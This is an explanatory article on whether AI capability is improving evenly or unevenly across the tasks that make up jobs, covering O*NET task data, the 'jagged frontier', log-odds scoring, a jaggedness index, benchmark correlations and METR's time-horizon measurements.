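# Is AI progress even or jagged across the tasks that make up jobs?

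## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and three meanings of uneven progress

Nearly every job consists of many different tasks, and artificial intelligence (AI) does some of them much better than others. A large language model, an AI program that learns from huge quantities of text and answers in text, can draft a letter to a client in seconds but may misjudge what the client is annoyed about. Forecasts of AI's effect on employment depend on whether this unevenness is fading. If AI improves at a similar pace on every kind of task, few parts of office work will stay beyond it for long. If it improves much faster on some tasks than on others, people will keep the tasks where it improves slowly, and the future of a job will depend on how much those tasks are worth.

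To study whether AI progress is even across job tasks, economists and AI researchers have used timed tests, ratings by experienced workers and records of what people use AI for. Their answers often seem to conflict. Some of the conflict is about facts, but a good part of it arises because people use "uneven" to mean at least three different things.

### Work as a list of tasks

Technology usually takes over particular tasks within an occupation rather than the whole occupation at once. Economists took up this way of thinking in earnest after Autor, Levy and Murnane examined which tasks computers could perform, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, as with bookkeeping sums and many assembly-line movements. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were not routine, because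 nobody could write down the rules, even though most adults can do both. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the underlying point in 1966, that people know more than they can tell.

In their model, output is Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. R and C are added together, so computers replace routine labour directly, and cheaper computers push down its pay. N^β multiplies the term containing that sum, so more computing power makes each hour of nonroutine work produce more. For example, a lawyer with a fast and complete search of the literature does better legal research. A computer can therefore replace some of a person's work and raise the value of the rest.

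The paper tested the idea against US data on the task content of jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, labour moved out of routine tasks and into problem-solving and communication, most of all in the industries that were computerising fastest. Almost half of the estimated effect of these shifts on demand for college graduates came from changes within the same occupations, which a count of job titles would have missed. Machines could also take over much of a job without matching the worker at every task. Cash machines, for example, took over much of what bank tellers did, though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

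Researchers who study AI and work mostly take their tasks from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes 923 occupations in detail. The current release, from August 2026, has 18,838 entries in its *Task Statements* file, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A task counts as core if it scores at least 67% on relevance and at least 3.0 on importance; the rest are supplemental. Tasks within a single occupation can be very different. The list for heart specialists, for example, includes calculating the area of a valve from blood-flow measurements, answering patients' questions about their health, and giving emergency care during a cardiac arrest.

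The list has limits that carry over into every study that uses it. Its task ratings cover importance, relevance and frequency but not hours, so researchers who want to know how long a task takes must ask workers or estimate. The ratings also go out of date. The August 2026 release updated them for 205 occupations and left the rest unchanged, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). The list also leaves out how tasks depend on one another, which matters a great deal when AI can do most of them.

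### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The 2003 distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks worked well for software that programmers wrote rule by rule. Language models learn patterns from examples instead, so they can do many tasks whose rules nobody could state. Workers and firms therefore lacked a good guide to what the new systems would do well.

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" for this situation comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 758 management consultants. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard Business School, 2026) dates the working paper to September 2023, when the phrase began to spread. The paper's diagram has a dashed line through tasks that people find about equally hard, and a jagged boundary that weaves back and forth across it. AI helps with tasks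 inside the boundary and does harm on tasks outside it. Generating ideas fell inside, to many people's surprise, while some models of the time struggled with basic arithmetic. Workers had no obvious way to tell beforehand where a given task would fall.

In the experiment, a task was inside the boundary if a person did it better with the AI than without. Most later writers use "jagged" for what the AI can do alone, which is the more useful sense for asking which tasks it might take over. The boundary also moves. Ethan Mollick, one of the experiment's authors, wrote in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that very hard mathematics had recently come inside, while running a vending machine was still outside.

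A similar observation dates from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could reach adult standards at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could acquire a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, place this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, at the start of the same line of research. Moravec's paradox gives a rule of thumb that reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard. The jagged frontier, however, divides tasks within desk work, where both the easy and the hard tasks consist of reading, thinking and writing, and no comparably simple rule separates them.

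Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind add that jaggedness only makes sense relative to people, who are also uneven. A model that did everything worse than people by the same margin would count as smooth on their definition. So would a model that was worse at tax law than at letter-writing to the same degree that people are. Its level of performance would still be uneven, because it would succeed more often at letters than at tax law, and an employer would care about that.

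### Level, rate and suddenness

This example uses three invented tasks from a small firm's accounts office: drafting a letter to a client, matching invoices to payments, and settling a disputed bill. The numbers below are an imaginary model's success rates on each task in two consecutive years.

| Pattern | Client letter | Matching invoices | Disputed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven level only | 70% → 75% | 50% → 55% | 30% → 35% |
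| Uneven rate, even level in the second year | 45% → 50% | 30% → 50% | 10% → 50% |
| Abrupt gain only | 5% → 90% | 5% → 90% | 5% → 90% |

In the top row, the model is much better at letters than at disputes, and the gap stays the same because every task gains five points. In the middle row, gains range from five points to forty, but the model scores the same on every task in the second year, so testing it only in that year would not reveal the uneven gains. This evenness is temporary, because tasks that improve at different rates must have uneven scores either before or after the gains. In the bottom row, the model goes from nearly useless to nearly reliable on every task within a year, and its scores are even across tasks in both years.

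Researchers can detect an uneven level of performance with a single round of testing. They can detect an uneven rate of improvement only by giving the same tasks to older and newer models. To detect sudden progress, they need several tests close together, because two tests a year apart can't distinguish a jump from a steady climb. A good deal of confident writing about AI and jobs uses evidence of an uneven level to make claims about the rate.

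The patterns also combine. In a study of worker ratings, the research group MIT FutureTech contrasts "crashing waves", which are sudden gains on a narrow set of tasks, with "rising tides", which are gradual gains across many tasks. AI can start at very different levels of ability on the tasks in a rising tide, so evidence of one doesn't show that AI is equally good at everything. In an interview with Sana Labs, Mollick informally described a mix of patterns. AI improved suddenly on some formerly weak tasks when reasoning models arrived (models that work through a problem in steps before answering), while coding improved steadily and long-form fiction remained terrible. This is one heavy user's impression, not a measurement, but the mix is plausible.

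AI can also suddenly become useful for a workflow when it improves at a single step. For more than a year, Mollick wrote, AI could pick out and summarise the content for a slide presentation but could only build the slides by writing code, with dull results. Then Google released a better image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and its NotebookLM application could draw each slide as a picture. The output quickly became useful because AI had improved at making the slides, though the intellectual part of the task had hardly changed.

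### Success rates, log-odds and the choice of scale

The table above measures progress in percentage points, which is only one way to measure it. Success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a model that succeeds at 95% of attempts cannot gain ten points, however much it improves. Statisticians therefore often use the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can always move further along the scale. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A rate of 90% means odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2, and a rate of 10% means log-odds of about −2.2.

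The main studies of AI and task length fit their curves on this scale. From ratings of leading models released up to August 2025, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the MIT FutureTech study, estimated a gain of 0.41 in log-odds per year. A gain of that size multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. Apply it to three tasks with different starting points and the results look like this:

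| Success rate now | One year later | Percentage points gained | Fall in failures | Rise in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 4 | 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 93% | 3 | 31% | 3% |

The three tasks improved equally in log-odds, but the middle task gained the most percentage points. The 90% task had the largest proportional drop in failures, and the 10% task had the largest proportional growth in successes. All of these results describe the same model in the same year. Mertens and colleagues give the general rule that the gain in percentage points per year is roughly 0.41 × p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. The gain is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end. A claim that AI improves at the same rate on all tasks therefore needs to specify the scale.

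The right scale depends on how the outputs are used. If a worker reads each output and redoes the bad ones, percentage points roughly measure the time saved. If the outputs go straight to customers, failures matter most, so a drop from ten errors in a hundred to seven is a substantial improvement, even though it is only three percentage points.

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that people who judge AI by its best performances see fast progress, because the peak keeps rising, while people who judge it by its worst see slow progress, because every model so far still makes basic mistakes somewhere. Which standard makes sense depends on the work. The best attempt matters most in mathematics, where one correct proof settles a question, while the worst matters most where a single mistake does irreversible harm.

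Scoring can even turn steady progress into a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and the result is worthless unless all ten are right. As reliability on each step climbs from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, success on the whole task goes from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. Morris and colleagues recount a years-long dispute over this point. Some researchers reported in 2022 that language models acquire "emergent" abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller models, and others replied that the jumps were artefacts of non-linear scoring. Even if the jumps do come from the scoring, an employer who needs all ten steps right still sees an abrupt change, despite the smooth gain on each step.

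### Two expectations about the gaps

Some people expect AI's broad gains to leave few tasks out of its reach. Mertens and colleagues conclude that workers may find it hard to protect themselves by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently does badly, because AI is improving at those tasks too. In a stronger version of this argument, which Mollick attributes to the writer Tomas Pueyo, human ability stays roughly fixed while AI's keeps growing. On this view, AI may always be relatively bad at running a vending machine, but that will hardly matter once AI does even its worst tasks better than people can.

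Others think the gaps may last. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner described three ways AI could progress. It could improve fastest at the tasks it already does well, improve equally at all tasks, or catch up on the tasks it does badly. Toner reports that many people expect it to catch up, for instance because AI that can do AI research could fix its own weaknesses. She grants that they might be right but argues for taking seriously the possibility that the weaknesses will last. She also allows that AI may still surpass people at most things in the long run and cause great disruption before then. Language models do not permanently learn from new experience, which is why Mollick doubts that the gaps will close. If that weakness persists, AI could be superhuman at much of a job and still need a person for the rest. *The Turing Valley*, by the economists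 Ide and Talamàs (2026), treats the two kinds of progress as separate paths with different effects on workers' earnings.

Both camps accept that AI is better at some tasks than others now. They disagree about how evenly it is improving, and about how soon it will do its weakest tasks well enough that a firm no longer wants a person doing them. Tasks that improve at the same rate can still reach that standard years apart. If the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year on every task, a task with a 50% success rate today would take a little over five years to reach 90%, and a task at 10% would take nearly eleven. A firm that requires 90% would therefore still need people for the second task for more than five years after it could hand over the first.

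## How to measure unevenness across skills

A model that scores 88% on a mathematics exam and 41% on a set of visual puzzles isn't necessarily better at mathematics, because the exam may be easier. Comparing the two skills requires a common unit. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed measuring how far the model stands above or below people on each skill. Their index of jaggedness can be worked out by hand, which shows how many choices go into the final number.

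### The jaggedness index, step by step

The calculation starts with a list of skills and a benchmark for each, which is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. For skill i, the model's z-score is its score xᵢ minus the average human score μᵢ, divided by the human standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average, higher than about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve.

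On some skills a model may be so far ahead that one enormous z-score would swamp the rest. Morris and colleagues therefore clip each z-score at a limit C, such as 3, in both directions:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The clipped z-scores together make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation:

J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

N is the number of skills and z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores. J is 0 if the model performs equally well relative to people on every skill. It reaches its maximum, C, if half the clipped scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

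The paper's worked example uses two Google models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics exam for strong American school students, marked out of 15. The human average is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The human average is 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z-score | J |
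|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 marks, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 marks, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two skills, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model improved on both tests but gained about five times as much on the puzzles, so its J fell while its average ability rose.

Two benchmarks are too few to show anything general about Gemini or AI, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. The tests also pushed the index down. A perfect mark on the mathematics exam is a z-score of only 2.50, so any successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most half a standard deviation there, compared with up to 2.6 on the puzzles. Almost any better model would therefore have looked less uneven. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, only because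 people's scores are distributed differently on the two.

### What moves the index besides the model

Clipping z-scores can reverse the trend in unevenness. For example, an invented model might have z-scores of 2, 2, 2 and −1 on four skills, and its successor 6, 5, 4 and 1.

| Model | J without clipping | J with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Newer | 1.87 | 0.87 |

The newer model's abilities are more spread out, but its index is lower because three of its four skills have reached the limit. Clipping is reasonable for some purposes. If AI already drafts letters better than 99.9% of people, further improvement seldom changes whether a firm needs a person to draft them. But clipping discards gains above the limit, so a falling J is poor evidence that AI is improving faster on its weak skills than on its strong ones.

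The choice of people matters as much. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline comes from people whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline is for people in general. Most adults would score close to zero on the mathematics exam, so if they were the baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. It would still fall from the first model to the second, but both values would be more than a third higher than in the worked example.

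Then there is the list of skills. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list: mental abilities taken from psychology, practical skills such as writing and coding, and the uses people actually make of AI. Practical skills are closest to the tasks in a job. A full list of them could run to thousands of entries, though, and a short one is hard to choose on principle. Even a single heading such as "vision" can hide very different results. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six leading models on 34 visual capabilities in September 2026. Some of the scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, next to human scores on the same benchmarks, were:

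| Visual skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with images | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

If a profile had only one entry for vision, this model could appear above, level with or far below people, depending on which row was used to represent vision. J also gives every skill equal weight, although no job depends on all skills equally. For example, being weak at pathology would rule a model out for work in a hospital laboratory but wouldn't matter in an accounts office.

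A model's score also depends on how the testers set it up. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the AI has to work out by playing. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that kept its hidden reasoning between steps. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. An employer would care most about the score in a set-up it can buy.

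Finally, the human baseline has a J of 0 by construction, because it is an average over many people and its z-score is 0 on every skill. No actual worker is that even. If people's scores on any two tests have a correlation of r, an individual's J on N skills will typically be about √[(1 − r)(1 − 1/N)]. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.5 on two skills and about 0.7 on many skills. By this rough estimate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was three times as uneven as an ordinary person on the two tests, and Gemini 3 Pro was a little less than twice as uneven.

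### One factor behind many benchmarks

J compares a model with people. Other researchers have compared models with one another and found that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

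Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure its strength with principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the first sum captures nearly all the variation, a single number per test-taker is almost as good as the full set of scores.

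In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Estimates for AI vary widely. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study of 591 models that found 66%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, with a positive weight on every benchmark listed. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored higher on it if they did well on tests of operating software over many steps, and lower if they did well on video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The title refers to "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models.

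Some of this disagreement comes from which models the researchers included. Any model released in 2025 beats any model from 2019 on almost every test, so a sample that covers many years will show a strong common factor whatever else affects the scores. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations.

Krakauer also used four benchmarks to look for change over time. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that models have started to specialise, but the evidence is thin. The later figure rests on four models, and scores on the older benchmarks were approaching the maximum. Once every model scores above 90% on a test, much of the remaining difference is noise, which weakens correlations whether or not models are specialising.

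Epoch has built a single scale on the common factor, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Its core is a logistic curve, set out in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(M − D)))

The log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark are a × (M − D), where M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The index therefore uses the same kind of scale as the main studies of job tasks. If a is 0.1 and D is 140, a model at 130 should score 27% and a model at 150 should score 73%. Epoch fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without step-by-step reasoning.

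### Why a common factor does not rule out large gaps

AI can be much better at some tasks than others, and improve at them at different rates, even when its scores share a strong common factor. Suppose three successive models score 70%, 75% and 80% on drafting letters, and 10%, 40% and 70% on reading clocks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one component explains 100% of the variation. But the oldest model scores 60 points lower on clocks than on letters, and clock reading has improved six times as fast.

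Principal-component analysis begins by subtracting each benchmark's average across models, which removes the differences between tasks that an employer would notice. The analysis then looks only at whether models that are above average on one test are above average on another. The Epoch formula includes the same differences in D, its difficulty term, so a test that is hard for every model gets a high difficulty even if a child could pass it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) states that the method reflects how hard tasks are for AI on average, not how hard they are for people.

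Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software also can't show whether the two skills improve at different rates over the long run, because Epoch AI scales every such score to rise at the same pace as its general index. They do reveal that Claude models do better in software than their general score predicts.

It is harder to explain why the common factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives every score, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but progress on job tasks would differ, because many of those tasks are too obscure for any developer to be working on them. AI would improve at them anyway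 in the deep world, but might hardly improve at them in the contingent world. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's heavy investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### Gold medals and clock faces

A well-known illustration of the gaps comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got only about 50% right, against 90.1% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Stanford HAI draws a similar contrast for robots, which succeed at 89.4% of tasks in one software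 simulation but only 12% of real household tasks.

The clock gap has since narrowed but not closed. When ClockBench launched in September 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of clocks correctly, according to The Decoder. The same model beat about 97% of the expert group in the mathematics example above. By September 2026 the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max, scored 66.7%, against 90.7% for people (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). That is a gain of about 2.6 in log-odds in a year, roughly six times the MIT FutureTech estimate for job tasks. The comparison is loose, because the clock figures track the single best model on a benchmark that grew in the meantime, but it suggests that AI can improve very quickly on a narrow weakness.

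Other visual gaps have closed. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests AI agents on drawing floor plans from apartment photographs, and Gemini 4 Carbon now matches the human score of 0.586. Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched, so even the lower of the two GPT-6 Astra results is a large jump.

Researchers keep finding new gaps between models and people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models in October 2026 on things most adults take in at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. Social situations were the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, which suggests they may struggle with work such as client meetings. Here too, scores are rising quickly, from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8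 to 30.5% for Opus 5 and 44.6% for Opus 5.5.

The steady discovery of new gaps in AI's skills is weaker evidence of lasting unevenness than it seems. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention than tests they pass. If so, the best-known examples will tend to be ones AI has not yet solved. To tell whether the gaps are shrinking overall, researchers would have to choose a list of skills in advance, retest new models on that same list, and measure how widely people vary on each skill. The tests would also have to leave room for higher scores at the top, which the mathematics exam did not.

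## How long a task AI can finish: METR's time horizons

The mathematics exam in the jaggedness example left better models little room to show improvement, because nobody can score more than full marks. Task length has no such limit in principle. Once a model can do tasks that take a skilled person an hour, testers can set it tasks that take a day. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that tests the abilities of AI systems, used this idea to put models from 2019 to 2026 on one scale. Its chart has persuaded many people that AI is improving exponentially. It is harder to tell from the chart whether AI is improving evenly, because the method reduces all of a model's results to a single length of time.

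### From timed tasks to a single number

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that require the skills of software engineers and researchers. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

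Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average were timed on most of these tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task, working as an agent, meaning it could run commands, see the results and try again. Automatic scoring marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

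Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. In terms of an intercept α and a slope β, the curve is:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length in minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the length of the task doubles. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are 0. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39, so the two horizons are:

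50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A ratio of five corresponds to a slope, β, of about 0.6. The table applies that slope to a hypothetical model with a one-hour horizon and to its successor with a two-hour horizon.

| Length of task | Success, one-hour horizon | Success, two-hour horizon | Percentage points gained |
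|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 86% | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 77% | 12 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| 2 hours | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| 4 hours | 23% | 35% | 12 |
| 8 hours | 14% | 23% | 9 |

If the slope β stays the same, each doubling of the horizon adds β to the log-odds of success at every task length. So when the horizon grows exponentially in hours, doubling at regular intervals, the log-odds rise in a straight line. The main studies of job tasks use this log-odds scale.

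The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work unattended. METR's agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take them much less than two hours. A two-hour horizon means about even odds of success on average across two-hour tasks, but the odds vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

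Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's kind of curve, the figure would have been about 60%. AI's ability is therefore uneven even among software tasks of the same length, and the horizon averages over the differences. The average can also rise smoothly while individual tasks switch quickly from failure to success, so a firm that cares about one task may see a much more abrupt change than METR's chart shows.

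### From one hour to twenty-seven

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. When METR first published the method in March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days, so the pace hardly depended on the success rate they chose.

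In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
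| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the task list thus shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same.

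Within weeks, the new list was also becoming too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could distinguish it from a better one. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

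METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. As a rough check, going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is close to METR's figure even though the tasks differ. METR also found that models did less well on work that requires judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

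With a slope of 0.6, the time horizon has to double about 7.3 times for the success rate on software tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%. This takes a little over two years at the November pace and more than four at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Progress is fast, but success rates for a whole class of tasks don't jump overnight.

Given this slope, METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 corresponds to a gain of roughly 1.7 in log-odds a year, about four times the MIT FutureTech estimate of 0.41 for job tasks. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because workers rated the job tasks and programs scored the software tasks. Still, a gap this wide suggests that AI has improved faster at software than at office work in general.

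### Horizons outside clean software tasks

METR's main tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025 it examined other domains and found that time horizons there were also growing exponentially, but from very different levels. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Even if AI's time horizons grew at the same speed on every kind of work, gaps of this size would leave some kinds years behind others. If AI's horizon is 100 times longer on one kind of work than on another, the shorter horizon is 6.6 doublings behind. That means a delay of two years if horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost four years if they double every seven months. A gap of 1,000 times would mean a delay of three years at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one.

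The method doesn't work everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian recount that on questions about videos, METR's researchers found only a low correlation between how long people took and how often AI succeeded. A horizon means little in such a domain, because longer tasks aren't reliably harder for the model. Comparisons between domains are safest where AI's success rate falls clearly as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues rated the longer software tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success improved at a similar speed on the messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is direct evidence that models' ability is uneven across tasks but improves at a fairly even rate. The range of work was narrow, though, because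 every task compared was scored automatically and none depended on winning over a client or colleague.

A model's time horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure the tasks. METR's testers came to each task without background knowledge, much as a freelancer or new employee would. Kwa and colleagues also tried models on a small set of METR's own coding jobs, on which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the staff's times would have predicted. If the same ratio held for longer work, a horizon of 27 hours would correspond to between one and a half and five and a half hours for an experienced employee. A firm estimating how much of its own staff's day AI could take over should start from this shorter range.

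Automatic scoring also overstates what models can do. Software can pass every test and still be unusable, for instance because it breaks a project's conventions or nobody else could maintain it. In follow-up work, METR found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole. A short news summary of METR's research, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects.

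A rejection rate of this size can leave a model with no 50% horizon at all. If reviewers reject half of the work that passes the tests, whatever its length, success by their standard can never exceed 50%, even on tasks where the model passes the tests every time. If the rejection rate then falls to a quarter while the horizon by automatic tests stays at ten hours, the horizon by the reviewers' standard becomes about four and a half hours, assuming a slope of 0.6. The work would be only somewhat more acceptable, but an employer would see the model go from unreliable at every length to even odds on half a day's work.

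These results establish that AI is better at passing tests than at producing work people accept, but not whether the gap is shrinking.

### Objections to the curve

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on the 228 tasks by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve f, shared by all 26 models:

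log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, with little change in difficulty in between. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On tasks not used to fit the curves, their curves predicted success better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures they used.

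In its March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR had already judged that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time it takes humans was unlikely to move the estimates outside their confidence intervals. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates did fall outside those intervals. Today's leading models are far beyond that range, and the long-run trend largely holds. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's ability, α/β, instead of its horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling.

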